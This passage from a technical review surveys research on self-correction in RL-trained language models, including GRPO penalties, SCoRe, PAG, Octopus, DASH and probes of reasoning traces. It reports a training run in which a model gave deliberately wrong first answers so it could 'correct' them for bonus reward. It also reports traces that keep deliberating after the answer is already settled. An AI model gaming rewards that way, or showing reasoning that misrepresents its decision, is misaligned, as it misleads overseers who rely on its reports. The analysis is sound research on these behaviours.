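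The worked example makes the penalty look more important than it was in training. A model is asked for 7 × 8, answers 54, tries again, answers 56 and stops. Zhao and colleagues give this trace an advantage of 0.5 and calculate the effect on each of the three numbers:

| Number behind | Effect of the reward | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | −0.099 | −0.186 |
| *b* | +0.099 | −0.079 |
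| *a* | +0.050 | −0.002 |

The reward lowers *p* here because it also reinforces the wrong first attempt. The penalty has a larger effect on *p*, 0.186, but the example applies it at full weight. The actual training run used a coefficient of 0.001, which would reduce the effect to about 0.0002. Attempts in the example have only eight tokens, but scaling the effect up to 500 tokens gives about 0.01, far below the reward's effect.

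The example also multiplies the drift of a whole attempt by its number of tokens. That drift is already the sum of the drift at each token, so this counts the length twice.

Neither theorem proves that decisions improve more than attempts over a training run. The proofs leave out clipping, which limits the size of a GRPO update, and Zhao and colleagues say the proofs don't address where training converges. The proofs also treat the penalty as part of the reward, whereas the training run adds it as a separate loss. A run without the penalty would test the argument directly, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

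Their results suggest that the penalty did not hinder attempts. At 3×9, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and both SFT versions score 1% or less, while the RL model gets about a fifth of its first attempts right.

The theory treats SFT as similar to a KL penalty with no reward to counter it. Imitation would then teach a model to write text that looks like retrying without teaching it when to retry, which would explain why Kang and colleagues found flat repair rates after SFT. But if retries in the training solutions follow wrong answers and stops follow right ones, a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones will predict the next token better. SFT therefore gives some signal about when to retry, though the model may learn a rule that works only on familiar problems or on the kinds of mistakes in its training examples.

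### What RL does to checking in very small models

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured checking separately from attempts by building models that do little besides attempt steps and check them. They trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. Each model writes one step of the working and then labels it right or wrong. If it labels the step wrong, the program discards the step and the model tries again from the same point.

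Yu and colleagues first trained the models by imitation, with labels from a program that checks each step exactly, and then applied outcome RL with GRPO. They compared checks that give a single label for the whole step with checks that label each small calculation in it.

When checking its work, a model can accept a wrong step or reject a right one. The table shows how often the model makes each error before and after RL, on multiplication problems within the training range whose longer number has six to eight digits. It also shows accuracy with retrying switched off and on. All figures are percentages.

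| Model and check | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Accuracy, retrying off | Accuracy, retrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million, single label | 2.4 → 55.5 | 23.6 → 1.8 | 56.9 → 73.6 | 62.2 → 77.0 |
| 4 million, detailed labels | 3.3 → 24.2 | 25.1 → 5.0 | 43.4 → 63.0 | 47.6 → 64.3 |
| 16 million, single label | 1.4 → 9.3 | 13.9 → 1.1 | 65.2 → 75.2 | 76.7 → 81.1 |
| 16 million, detailed labels | 2.5 → 25.2 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 65.9 → 76.3 | 76.4 → 77.8 |

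RL made all four models more accurate but also made them accept many more wrong steps. The 4-million-parameter model with a single label went from catching nearly all of its wrong steps to missing more than half of them. Yu and colleagues call this an optimistic bias. In 25 cases across both tasks, RL reduced rejections of correct steps by more than 5 points, and in 20 of those cases the model also accepted more wrong steps.

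The last two columns show where the gain came from. The same 4-million-parameter model improved by 16.7 points with retrying switched off and by 14.8 with it on, because the benefit of retrying shrank from 5.3 points before RL to 3.4 after. In the 16-million-parameter model with detailed labels, that benefit shrank from 10.5 points to 1.5. In all four models, the whole gain came from better attempts, and retrying contributed less after RL than before.

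Part of the decline is natural, since better attempts leave fewer mistakes to catch. In the 4-million-parameter model with a single label, the share of steps that were correct when first written rose from 77.6% to 89.9%. But checking itself probably got worse too. The model's sensitivity *d*′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.0, meaning it was worse at telling wrong steps from right ones, and its criterion *c* rose from about −0.6 to 1.1, meaning it was much more reluctant to reject any step. Kou and colleagues applied the same measures to "wait" in OLMo-3, where RL shifted both in the opposite direction. However, the mistakes that remain after RL may be harder to spot, which would lower *d*′ without any loss of skill.

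Yu and colleagues explain the bias by the cost of rejecting right steps. If a model writes a right step with probability μ, accepts a wrong one with probability *e*₊ and rejects a right one with probability *e*₋, then a solution that needs *n* correct steps takes on average

number of steps written = *n* ÷ [(1 − μ)*e*₊ + μ(1 − *e*₋)]

With μ = 0.8, *e*₊ = 0.2 and *e*₋ = 0.3, a ten-step solution takes about 17 steps. If *e*₋ rises to 0.8, it takes 50. A model with a limited budget can then run out of steps, so training rewards it for rejecting less. Rejecting less is also easy to learn, because the model only has to make one label more likely than the other.

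RL can also change how often a model checks its work. Yu and colleagues made checks optional. When they sampled more randomly during RL, at a temperature of 1.25, the 4-million-parameter model checked its multiplication steps much more often after training. At a temperature of 1, checks stayed rare. The researchers suggest that RL encourages checking when a model's retries are varied enough to find a right answer.

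Learning to check can also improve attempts directly. Before RL, the 1-million-parameter model solved 2.0% of the six- to eight-digit problems. After it had also learned to label whole steps, it solved 52.7% of them with retrying switched off. Learning detailed labels gave this model no such benefit, so extra training time alone can't explain the gain. The 16-million-parameter model did not get this benefit from learning to label whole steps.

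Something similar may explain the difference between the two SFT versions that Zhao and colleagues trained. At 3×5, accuracy was 6% when the training solutions had no retries and 94% when they did. Retrying alone could produce that difference only if the model rejected more than 99% of its wrong answers, so its attempts must have improved as well. The two sets of solutions may also have shown the working differently.

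### Whether a retry is a fresh attempt

The formula for accuracy assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance *p* of being right, no matter how many have failed. This is unlikely to hold if some problems are harder than others. Suppose *p* is 0.4 for half of the problems and 0 for the other half, so that it averages 0.2 as in the earlier example. With *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.5, the model solves 57% of the first half and none of the second, or about 28% overall instead of 33%. Retrying now adds 8 points instead of 13, because most retries are on problems the model can't solve.

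A language model also has its earlier attempt in context when it retries. This makes the retry worse than a fresh attempt if the model copies a wrong partial product into the new working, but it may instead help the model correct the one wrong digit and keep the rest.

Zhao and colleagues report that the formula predicts the RL model's accuracy to within the margin of error at every size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they take *p*, *a* and *b* from the same solutions whose accuracy they predict. Only the success of the retries really tests the formula, and with 100 problems that test could easily miss a 5-point difference. They also excluded solutions that exceeded the 8,192-token limit, many of which probably contained repeated failures.

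The small transformers offer a stricter test because they never see a rejected step, so their retries are fresh in that sense. These retries still succeed much less often than the formula would predict. Before RL, the 4-million-parameter model with a single label wrote a right step 77.6% of the time, rejected 23.6% of right steps and accepted 2.4% of wrong ones. If every retry were equally good, about 99% of the steps it finally accepted would be right. Even an eight-step solution would then succeed about 93% of the time, but the measured accuracy was 62.2%.

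The likely reason is that a model's failures cluster on steps it hasn't learned. Yu and colleagues note in an appendix that after several rejected attempts, the model has probably reached a state it handles badly. They derive a condition that guarantees a benefit from retrying even when attempts get worse. If retries stay equally good, the two checking error rates only have to add up to less than 1, so with μ = 0.8 and *e*₊ = 0.2, *e*₋ can be anything below 0.8. If the chance of writing and accepting a right step can drop by a quarter with each try, the guarantee requires *e*₋ to be below 0.12. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it would require *e*₋ to be below 0.16 even with no decline, so retrying may still help when *e*₋ is well above 0.12.

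### Why multiplication differs from competition mathematics

Multiplication has an exact procedure, and once a model has learned it, its mistakes are mostly slips, such as a wrong carry. Redoing the work is more likely to fix a slip than to fix a wrong approach, which causes many mistakes on competition problems.

Checking a product also takes little work. In 347 × 582,916 = 202,271,852, for example, the last digit has to be 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, and the product has to be a little over 200 million because 350 × 580,000 = 203 million. If two separate calculations give the same nine-digit number, both are almost certainly right. There are fewer such checks for a competition answer, and a second solution often relies on the same assumption as the first. Zhao and colleagues don't report which checks their model used, so how much they contributed is unknown.

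The starting models differ too. The MiroMind models had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and rechecked their answers before RL began. If Zhao and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it hadn't trained on those traces and had more to learn about retrying. But it would also have had few correct solutions to learn from at first. At its 5% accuracy on 3×5 problems, only about a third of groups of eight solutions would contain a right answer, and the 4×5 problems in the training set are probably harder.

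The gain from retrying also depends on how many first answers are wrong. With *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.5, retrying adds almost 17 points when 42% of first attempts are right, but fewer than 5 points when 90% are right. Testing outside the training range lowers first-attempt accuracy to levels where retrying helps most. Within the training range, the RL model was no more accurate than the SFT model with retries.

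However, low first-answer accuracy can't be the whole explanation. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 33.8% of its first answers right, leaving many to correct. If it had rejected half of its wrong answers and made a fresh attempt each time, its accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Kang and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 35.4%, which in this formula corresponds to rejecting only about 7% of wrong answers. Either the model seldom recognized that its answer was wrong, or its retries were much worse than fresh attempts.

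## Training that rewards correction itself

In the competition-mathematics studies, models seldom corrected a wrong answer once they had stated it. This could be a limit of the models or a result of rewarding only the final answer. Several groups have tested the second explanation by adding a reward for successful corrections.

### Why a final-answer reward favors the first answer

A correct first answer earns the full reward and leaves nothing to correct. As first answers improve, there are therefore fewer traces from which the model could learn to correct mistakes.

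Kumar and colleagues tested a simple version of two-attempt training. The model answered a problem, received an instruction to fix any error, and answered again. The reward depended only on the second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon changed few of its answers on the second attempt.

Successful corrections are also rare to begin with. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and text. The model then changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.3% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 0.2%. With successful corrections in 0.3% of cases, only about one in 21 groups of 16 solutions would contain one to reinforce.

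Showing the model examples of correction first did not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the related Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to write two complete solutions separated by a marker, using data that included corrected mistakes. They then used RL to reward correct second answers. The first and second answers had nearly identical accuracy throughout training.

### SCoRe: two attempts and a bonus for improving

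Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) in 2024 to avoid this outcome. It has two training stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps first answers close to those of the starting model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by improving on the second attempt. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and a bonus depends on the change between them. Leaving out the KL penalty,

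total reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. The table uses α = 2 as an illustration.

| First answer → second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |

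They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way and tested it on 500 MATH problems. For comparison, they trained another version with RL on single answers. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Model | First attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| RL on single answers | 61.8 | – | – | 59.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

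SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy by 23.0 points. Better first answers accounted for 7.4 of those points, and better revision accounted for the other 15.6, about two thirds of the gain. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

The starting model's second attempt is also a low baseline, since a user could have kept its first answer. SCoRe gained 11.8 points over that first answer, with 7.4 from better first answers and 4.4 from correction. A model trained with RL on single answers is a stronger baseline. It got 61.8% right in one attempt, and SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher after two attempts, a difference of 13 problems out of 500.

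Single-answer RL had also raised net correction from −11.2 to −2.4 points, although the training included no second attempts. An ordinary outcome reward can therefore make a model less likely to worsen its answers when it revises them.

On programming problems, the whole gain came from correction. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-attempt accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while its second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The model saw no test results between attempts. HumanEval has only 164 problems, but the trained model fixed about 25 programs and broke about 5, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

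In all of these tests, the model was prompted that its solution might contain an error, which is similar to the forced reconsideration in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study. SCoRe therefore doesn't show how often a model would start a useful recheck on its own.

### The same comparison on open models

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reimplemented SCoRe and tested it on three open models. They compared it with PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier). A model using PAG judges its first answer and writes a second only if it judges the first to be wrong. Training rewards accurate judgments as well as right answers. For two of the models, the table shows first-answer accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, then net correction in percentage points.

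| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 − 0.8 | 28.7 − 2.1 |
| RL on single answers | 61.6 + 0.8 | 32.4 + 0.0 |
| RL on two answers | 62.1 + 1.9 | 33.3 + 2.1 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 + 2.0 | 32.0 + 3.2 |
| PAG | 62.2 + 3.0 | 35.1 + 1.6 |

On Qwen, better first answers accounted for 8.7 points of SCoRe's 11.5-point accuracy gain and 9.0 of PAG's 12.8. Correction accounted for a larger share on Llama, with 5.3 of SCoRe's 8.6 points and 3.7 of PAG's 10.1. PAG's final accuracy was higher than that of RL on single answers by 2.8 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama.

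SCoRe's extra stage made little difference in this comparison. Ordinary RL on two answers scored within 0.2 points of SCoRe on both models, even though the Qwen model trained that way soon rarely changed its answers. A model that seldom revises can still have a positive net correction if its few revisions are good. The version of SCoRe tested here may also differ from the original, whose code is not public.

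### When a bonus rewards deliberate mistakes

Under SCoRe's bonus with α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn 2. A model could therefore earn more by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. First-attempt accuracy rose on MATH, so there is no sign that SCoRe taught the model to do this there.

One of Ding and colleagues' training runs gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong first answer, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 steps, the model began to give wrong first answers that its own reasoning contradicted. In one example, the lengths AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5 and AC is 25. The model correctly worked out that AB is 10, which was option B, but answered D. On its second attempt, it solved the problem again and answered B.

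Under the identity used throughout, this trace counts as repaired. When the reward depends on net correction, net correction can therefore rise without any real improvement, so one also has to check first-answer accuracy.

Ding and colleagues' remedy, called Octopus, separates the two skills. The model writes eight pairs of solutions to a problem, and Octopus combines each first solution with each second one to make 64 pairs, many of which go from wrong to right. At first, training updates only the second solution in each pair, so the model gains nothing by making the first one worse. Later it updates first solutions too, but only in pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong.

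This method widened the gap between first and second answers during training, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of the model. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks reached 71.7%, compared with 62.2% for the starting model and 70.7% for the best run with an ordinary outcome reward.

Ding and colleagues don't give first-answer accuracy for these averages, so we can't tell how much of the 9.5-point gain comes from better first answers and how much from self-correction. Their plot for one benchmark, MMStar, shows higher accuracy after the marker than before it. Some of the 1.0-point advantage over ordinary RL may also come from the fine-tuning data, because a larger model with access to the right answers wrote the second solutions.

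### Rewarding useful reflection

Reasoning models recheck their work within a single trace, without a fixed second attempt. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tried to improve those rechecks. They had each model solve problems and critique its own solutions, then fine-tuned it on the critiques that reached the right conclusion. Next, they applied GRPO with rewards for both reflection and the final answer.

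GPT-4o scored the reflection in each trace from 0 to 10. A reflection that approved a wrong step or rejected a right one scored at most 2, and one that found and fixed an error scored at least 6. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the two AIME contests, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Starting model | Before | After critique fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 42.5 | – |
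| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 69.8 | – |

Critique fine-tuning barely helped the models with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use their own critiques. However, the RL stage added 3.4 points to both the 1.5B and 7B models, so the small models' weakness seems to lie in the fine-tuning stage.

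Whether the reflection reward produced the RL gain is less certain. In training curves for DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, runs with only one of the two rewards leveled off at about 42% to 44%, and the run with both peaked near 49%. But the finished model scored 44.2% on that contest in the main results, barely above the single-reward runs.

These scores don't separate first answers from net correction. Wang and colleagues report that the 7B model's "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection words that appear in correct traces, rose from 0.38 to 0.54. But this ratio rises with accuracy even if reflection does nothing. If every trace contained the same number of reflection words, the ratio would equal the accuracy.

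A smaller test isolates correction by holding the first answers fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered the 30 AIME 2024 problems and got 7 right. Wang and colleagues then asked the 7B model to critique and correct those answers at each stage of its training.

| Model correcting the answers | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| After critique fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
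| After RL | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 |

All of the improvement here is net correction, but it may not come from better detection of mistakes. The RL-trained model solves 63.1% of these problems on its own, so it could have reached 50% by ignoring the given answers and solving the problems from scratch.

Before training, the model solved 55.6% of the problems on its own but repaired only 1 of 23 wrong answers. It could probably have solved many of the problems on which it left a wrong answer in place. Unless it misunderstood the task, much of its weakness was in how it treated an existing answer, and training changed that.

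### DASH: credit for each change of answer

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DASH (Drift-Aware Advantage Shaping), which rewards correction within a trace without using a judge model. A program finds candidate answers by looking for phrases such as "the answer is", compares each candidate with the reference answer, and gives separate credit to the text leading up to each one. "Drift" refers to traces that state the right answer and then end on a wrong one.

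In the earlier problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, the right answer is 47. A trace might state 53, then 47, then 47 again, and finally 48. Because its final answer is wrong, GRPO might give every token an advantage of −0.6. The table shows what DASH would do with an advantage of the same size.

| Part of the trace | Rule | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
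| Start to 53 | Weak positive credit, because the trace later states the right answer | +0.06 |
| 53 to 47 | Full credit for reaching the right answer | +0.6 |
| 47 to 47 | Reduced credit for confirming it again | +0.3 |
| 47 to 48 | Penalty that grows along the segment, up to three times its initial size | −0.6 to −1.8 |

The third value assumes that each repeat halves the credit. The example also leaves out a change DASH makes to the reward itself. A drifting trace gets a small partial reward, which is larger when the trace ends soon after leaving the right answer.

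The rule does little to discourage a wrong first answer. In the example, the working that led to 53 gets weak positive credit. If the trace had ended on 47, that working would have received full credit, as it does under GRPO. In a trace that never states the right answer, the text before the first candidate answer gets no credit or blame.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, the model from their comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 56.95% to 57.48% when they added DASH to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when they added it to Dr. GRPO.

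| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

Most of DASH's 1.32-point average advantage over Dr. GRPO comes from MinervaMath, where it led by 4.1 points, or 11 of 272 problems attempted once each. Its average advantage on the other three benchmarks is 0.4 points. On AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues found the most drift, DASH scored 2.8 points lower than Dr. GRPO. Results on other models are more encouraging. Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on an OLMo-3 model and by 4.1 points on Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

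The partial reward for drifting traces seems essential. Without it, the GRPO version's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, lower than the model's accuracy before any RL.

Lee and colleagues measured productive correction by counting contradictions that the model noticed and then resolved. Correct traces averaged 0.92 of these with DASH and 0.47 with GRPO. They detected contradictions by phrases such as "can't be right", so the count doesn't show whether the model had already stated an answer.

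In the paper's printed example, a problem about circles that touch each other, the model found that a distance of 3 was impossible and corrected its picture of how they touch before calculating the answer, 293. This is a step-level correction, which would raise first-answer accuracy.

In two other examples, the model before training produces the right answer several times but runs out of tokens while rechecking it, whereas the DASH model checks briefly and stops. Stopping sooner would raise net correction without repairing any mistake. Lee and colleagues don't report first-answer accuracy, so the gain from DASH can't be split between these routes. Their plots often show AIME traces with a wrong intermediate answer recovering more frequently after DASH, but how much this added to accuracy also depends on how many such traces there were.

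### Retrying with an outside checker

All of these methods use reference answers during training, but at test time the model has to judge whether an answer is wrong without them. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the checker in place at test time. The checker flags each wrong answer, and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times. A right answer ends the process, so the model can't replace it with a wrong one. In the multiplication study's formula for attempting and retrying, this sets both *a* and *b* to 1.

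Using an answer key or checker to stop a model once its answer is right can turn a loss from self-correction into a gain, as it did for GPT-4 in the study by Huang and colleagues. If a checker had done this for SCoRe's starting model, the model would have gained 4.6 points instead of losing a net 11.2.

With two attempts and a checker,

accuracy = *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂

where *p*₁ is the chance that the first attempt is right and *p*₂ the chance that the second is right after the first has failed. As in the earlier formula for net correction, but with no right answers spoiled, raising *p*₁ by one point raises accuracy by only 1 − *p*₂ points.

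Ildiz and colleagues built this factor into CAL-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. It rewards each attempt for its own result but multiplies the first attempt's advantage by 1 − *p*₂, with *p*₂ estimated from the current group. They compared it with a version that weights both attempts equally and with ordinary GRPO, which gives the whole sequence one reward.

Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH with up to 512 tokens per attempt. CAL-GRPO reached the highest accuracy within two attempts, mainly through better second attempts, while equal weights put more emphasis on getting the first attempt right. The credit rule therefore affected which skill improved, even though every version used the same checker. They report the two success rates only as curves, which show the direction of the difference but not the exact split of the gain. The second-attempt rates also cover different sets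 of first-attempt failures.

An artificial task in the same study shows how a model can use the checker's message that its first attempt failed. The model has to reach a goal through one of two states, one of which is a trap chosen at random. The first attempt succeeds at most half of the time. Guessing again after a failure raises total accuracy to 75%, while always switching to the other state raises it to 100%. Accuracy stalled near 75% during training, and CAL-GRPO passed that level earlier than the other two methods. Without the checker's message, switching would be no better than keeping the first route, and accuracy would stay at 50%.

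## What a long reasoning trace shows about how the answer was reached

The studies discussed so far compared many traces against an answer key. A user usually has one trace and no key, and has to judge the answer partly by how the trace reads. A long trace looks careful, the word "wait" looks like a sign of doubt, and an answer that passed the model's own check looks more reliable than one it never checked.

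### Length and care

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues tested whether longer traces and more checking are associated with correct answers. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b. The questions were 300 contest mathematics problems at six levels of difficulty and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. A language model labeled each passage as progress or review, where review means rereading, checking or withdrawing earlier work. Its labels agreed with human labels 90% of the time.

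Hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. To isolate the differences between attempts at the same question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's average length and accuracy from each trace's length and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model's traces on one question average 10,000 characters and 75% of them are right, a right trace of 8,000 characters counts as −2,000 for length and +0.25 for correctness, and a wrong trace of 14,000 characters counts as +4,000 and −0.75.

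After this adjustment, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of review were more accurate for most models. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easier problems, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with more review on mathematics overall.

Even so, length may be a symptom of an attempt in trouble, like the changes of approach that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted. Feng and colleagues looked for a better measure of trouble by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the branches that the reasoning model gave up on:

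failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches ÷ all steps

A lower fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models and on both question sets, which was not true of length or review.

They argue that abandoned branches also cause wrong answers. In one test, they sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction of steps in abandoned branches, which beat a random choice by roughly 5% to 13% on AIME 2025. But this doesn't show that abandoned branches cause wrong answers, because the method would work just as well if they were only a reliable symptom.

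Editing the traces is a more direct test. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and cut each one off at the end of an abandoned branch. The model then continued the trace eight times with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
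|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch helped every time, but the choice of traces exaggerates the benefit. All of them had ended in wrong answers, and in such traces the chance of reaching the right answer tends to fall as the reasoning goes on. Returning to an earlier point would therefore usually help even if the deleted text had done no harm. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would have shown how much of the gain came from simply going back.

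A reader with only one trace can't compare it with other attempts at the same question. The trace may be long because the problem is hard, because the attempt is going wrong, or because the model tends to recheck its work, and none of these is a reason to trust the answer more.

### "Wait" and doubt

When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word, correctly counted three, and then wrote "Wait, but I think I might be making a mistake here". *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) traces such doubts to a guess the model forms on reading the question. Here the guess was two, which conflicted with the count.

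Dang and colleagues measured these guesses by making the model skip its reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question, and compared the results with its answer after full reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. In the main results, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guess was further from the final answer. In the cases they plotted, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the guess was near or far, and most of the extra text came afterwards. This is some evidence against the explanation that the questions with longer traces were harder.

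They then ran two causal tests on the 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had stated an answer, so that the model could not use the question to arrive at the same guess again.

| Task | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it, question kept | Tokens after it, question deleted | Accuracy, kept → deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (Chinese) | 245 | 837 | 537 | 73.4 → 72.9 |
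| Logic puzzles | 4,922 | 1,399 | 936 | 27.2 → 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 5,773 | 2,683 | 63.3 → 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 9,106 | 5,980 | 36.7 → 46.7 |

The model wrote a third to a half less after its first answer, with little or no loss of accuracy. The AIME gains amount to one problem in 2024 and three in 2025. But without the question, the model also couldn't check whether it had read the problem correctly, so it may have stopped sooner because it had less to check.

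In the other test, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself. They chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guess had been close to its final answer. For each question, they fine-tuned the model on 50 sentences that stated a wrong count, then asked it the question. Its traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 when the false sentences were about other questions. On 500 questions where the guess had been far from the final answer, teaching the model the right count shortened the average trace from 601 tokens to 412. These results are good evidence that a conflicting guess causes longer reasoning, at least for one model on a simple task.

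"Wait" can therefore reflect a real conflict between the model's immediate guess and its working, and still be poor evidence against the answer. On AIME 2024, the most common immediate guess was right for at most 3% of the problems, while full reasoning solved 63% to 77%. When the two disagree on such problems, the working is usually more reliable. But "wait" can also follow a real mistake, as in the planted-error test by Kou and colleagues, so a reader has to check what comes next to tell which case it is.

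### When the answer is already settled

A model may also go on writing as if it were undecided when its answer will no longer change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe trained on the model's internal activity predicted the choice.
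- The model itself had to stop and answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it pointed to, or reported that it couldn't tell.

The results depended on question difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before it was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

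Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe and the text reader improve over the trace. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the answer forms. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the text reader lagged behind the probe even on hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. At the start of the trace, the probe was less accurate at predicting the answers of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU questions.

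They also examined turning points, which are passages of backtracking, reconsideration or stated realization. They write that these occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but their counts show a weaker pattern. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. Those traces still contained 20 turning points per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 per 1,000 in the other traces.

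The timing was inconsistent too. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the shift. A turning point therefore suggests that the model was unsure at some stage, but only weakly indicates that its answer changed at that moment.

In a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, yet the model went through all four options three times. By contrast, in a trace on a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's confidence was at first about 90% in the answer that would be right for Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the trace mentioned the difference between the versions.

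Probes can also mislead because, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a model's internal activity must contain whatever word it is about to write. They trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in a synthetic puzzle. The probes identified that option 96.6% of the time but the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, however, probes identified the final answer more easily than the next option mentioned. That setting is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answers also support the probe results.

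For problems without answer options, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer at each cut. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence with this jump the commitment boundary. It came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, and 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B. Confidence stayed high after it, even though the later text often contained hedges and rechecks.

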